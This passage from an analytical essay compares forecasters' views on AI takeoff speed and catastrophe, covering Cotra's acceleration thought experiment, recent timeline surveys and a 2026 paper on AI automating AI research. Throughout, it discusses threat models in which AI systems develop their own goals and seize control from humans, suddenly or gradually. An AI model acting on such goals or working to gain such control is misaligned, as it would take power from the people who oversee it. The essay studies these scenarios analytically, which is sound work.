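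Soares had left recursive self-improvement out of his sharp left turn in 2022. Holden Karnofsky, who discussed the subject with him at length, identified a different disagreement, over whether training an AI to roughly human level would almost inevitably give it ambitious goals of its own. Soares thought such goals would be very hard to avoid, while Karnofsky thought it could go either way. Karnofsky wrote in 2023 that he expected an explosive takeoff by historical standards, perhaps with only months between human-level AI and something far more capable. He still gave humanity a better than 10% chance of avoiding an AI takeover through little more than luck, although fast-takeoff forecasts often come with near-certainty of doom.

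Kokotajlo changed his argument more openly than the other researchers discussed here. He stopped relying on a lead that grows with takeoff speed, but he still took sudden takeover seriously in *AI 2027*. This is consistent with the thesis only if he had another reason to take it seriously. His reason was that he believed AI would automate research and people would trust it with factories and weapons.

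Alexander's part in *AI 2027* is harder to interpret as a change of mind. He had followed the argument since the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate of 2008, and in 2022 he explained both sides without fully joining either. He could also have helped write the scenario without thinking it the most likely one. He suspected that people adjust their estimates of when AI will arrive to match the mood of the time, but he trusted Davidson's figure for takeoff speed more because there was no established mood for it to match.

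Cotra's report on the computing power needed for human-level AI pointed to its arrival in about 2050, and she later moved her estimate to about 2040. Alexander reports that Davidson's model of AI speeding up AI research helped persuade her. Her beliefs about takeoff therefore changed her forecast of when AI would arrive, but nothing here suggests that they changed which catastrophe she feared.

AI Impacts lists Christiano, Cotra, Yudkowsky and Bostrom as all probably accepting the same basic argument, despite their disputes about speed. The argument is that people will build highly competent AI systems with goals of their own, and that those systems will gain the power to run the future in ways that are bad for humans. It doesn't specify how fast this happens or whether one system or many take over.

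### The worried and the unworried

Cotra has recently argued that takeoff speed still explains most of the disagreement over AI risk, but that what people disagree about has changed. Ten years ago, people who weren't worried often thought human-level AI was a century away. Many of them now expect it within a decade, and she suspects they stay calm because they think changing the physical world will take a very long time.

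To make this testable, she asks readers to imagine that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers who improve things like batteries, materials and robots. She then asks how many years of progress, at the old human rate, those fields would make each calendar year.

On the fast view, physical technology hardly changes for some months while AI improves itself, and then centuries of progress arrive within months, weeks or even days. On the slow view, AI can't speed up much until robots can also build the chips, machines and power supplies it needs. Outsiders would see this happening, but the world would still become unrecognisable within years. Cotra describes sceptics as expecting no takeoff at all. They expect research to go a little faster, or AI merely to keep economic growth at 2% when it would otherwise have declined.

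How much AI speeds up science would affect how much a lead in AI matters. If science sped up enough and the lead didn't shrink, a six-month lead could put a project decades ahead in weapons technology, as in Kokotajlo's soft takeoff. If science ran at only twice its old speed, the same lead would amount to one year of progress at the old speed, and the project would have trouble defeating a well-armed neighbour.

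She has a good point about one kind of sceptic, since it's hard to fear being overpowered by something that adds only half a percentage point to growth. But she is guessing at other people's reasons, and researchers could test her guess with a survey. She also acknowledges that differing definitions make forecasts hard to compare. Suppose two people both expect superintelligence in 2032. If one would call a 2027 system human-level and the other would wait until 2031, they will report takeoffs of five years and one year while expecting the same events.

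Her argument also doesn't show that takeoff speed decides between the stories. Her fast and slow takeoffs are both views held by people worried about AI, and those who hold the slow view can fear either a sudden takeover or a gradual one. Both groups disagree with the sceptics about whether AI will transform the world within years or hardly at all. Some worried people don't fit this division, because they fear a loss of control that takes much longer. One of Adamczewski's readers was confident that a 200-year takeoff would be slow enough to be safe, but grew less confident the shorter the takeoff.

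### Recent surveys and the September 2026 paper

Large surveys have mostly asked about dates, and two people who give the same date could expect quite different takeoffs. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reported that its median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050, assuming it arrives this century, and its median superforecaster (a person with an exceptional forecasting record) in 2047. Its definition required AI to beat all but the best tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert substantially underestimates progress.

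People closer to the research have made bolder forecasts about AI that improves AI. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance that an AI would build its successor with no human involvement at about 30% by 2027 and roughly 60% by the end of 2028, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* (May 2026). In September, Clark joined Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and others in a paper on the same subject. According to the paper, as reported in Exame's *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study*, some tentative extrapolations suggest AI could automate months-long research projects by the middle of 2028.

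A rough calculation with METR's figures gives a similar answer. In March 2026, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded about half the time at tasks of at least 16 hours. If that length doubles every 4.2 months, it reaches roughly 1,400 hours by June 2028, or eight to nine months of full-time work. At the older rate of doubling every seven months, it reaches about 230 hours, or six weeks. The forecast depends heavily on whether the recent pace lasts and whether success at software tasks carries over to open-ended research.

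Hinton and Bengio had been warning about AI for years, so their names on such a paper are no surprise. Pachocki and Clark work for companies that are trying to automate AI research, so they have better information than most outsiders but also a commercial interest in people believing that it will work. The extrapolation is about how soon AI could do the research. Anyone who accepts it has reason to expect a faster takeoff, but would need other reasons to expect one AI to seize control, many AIs to seize it together, or people to hand it over.
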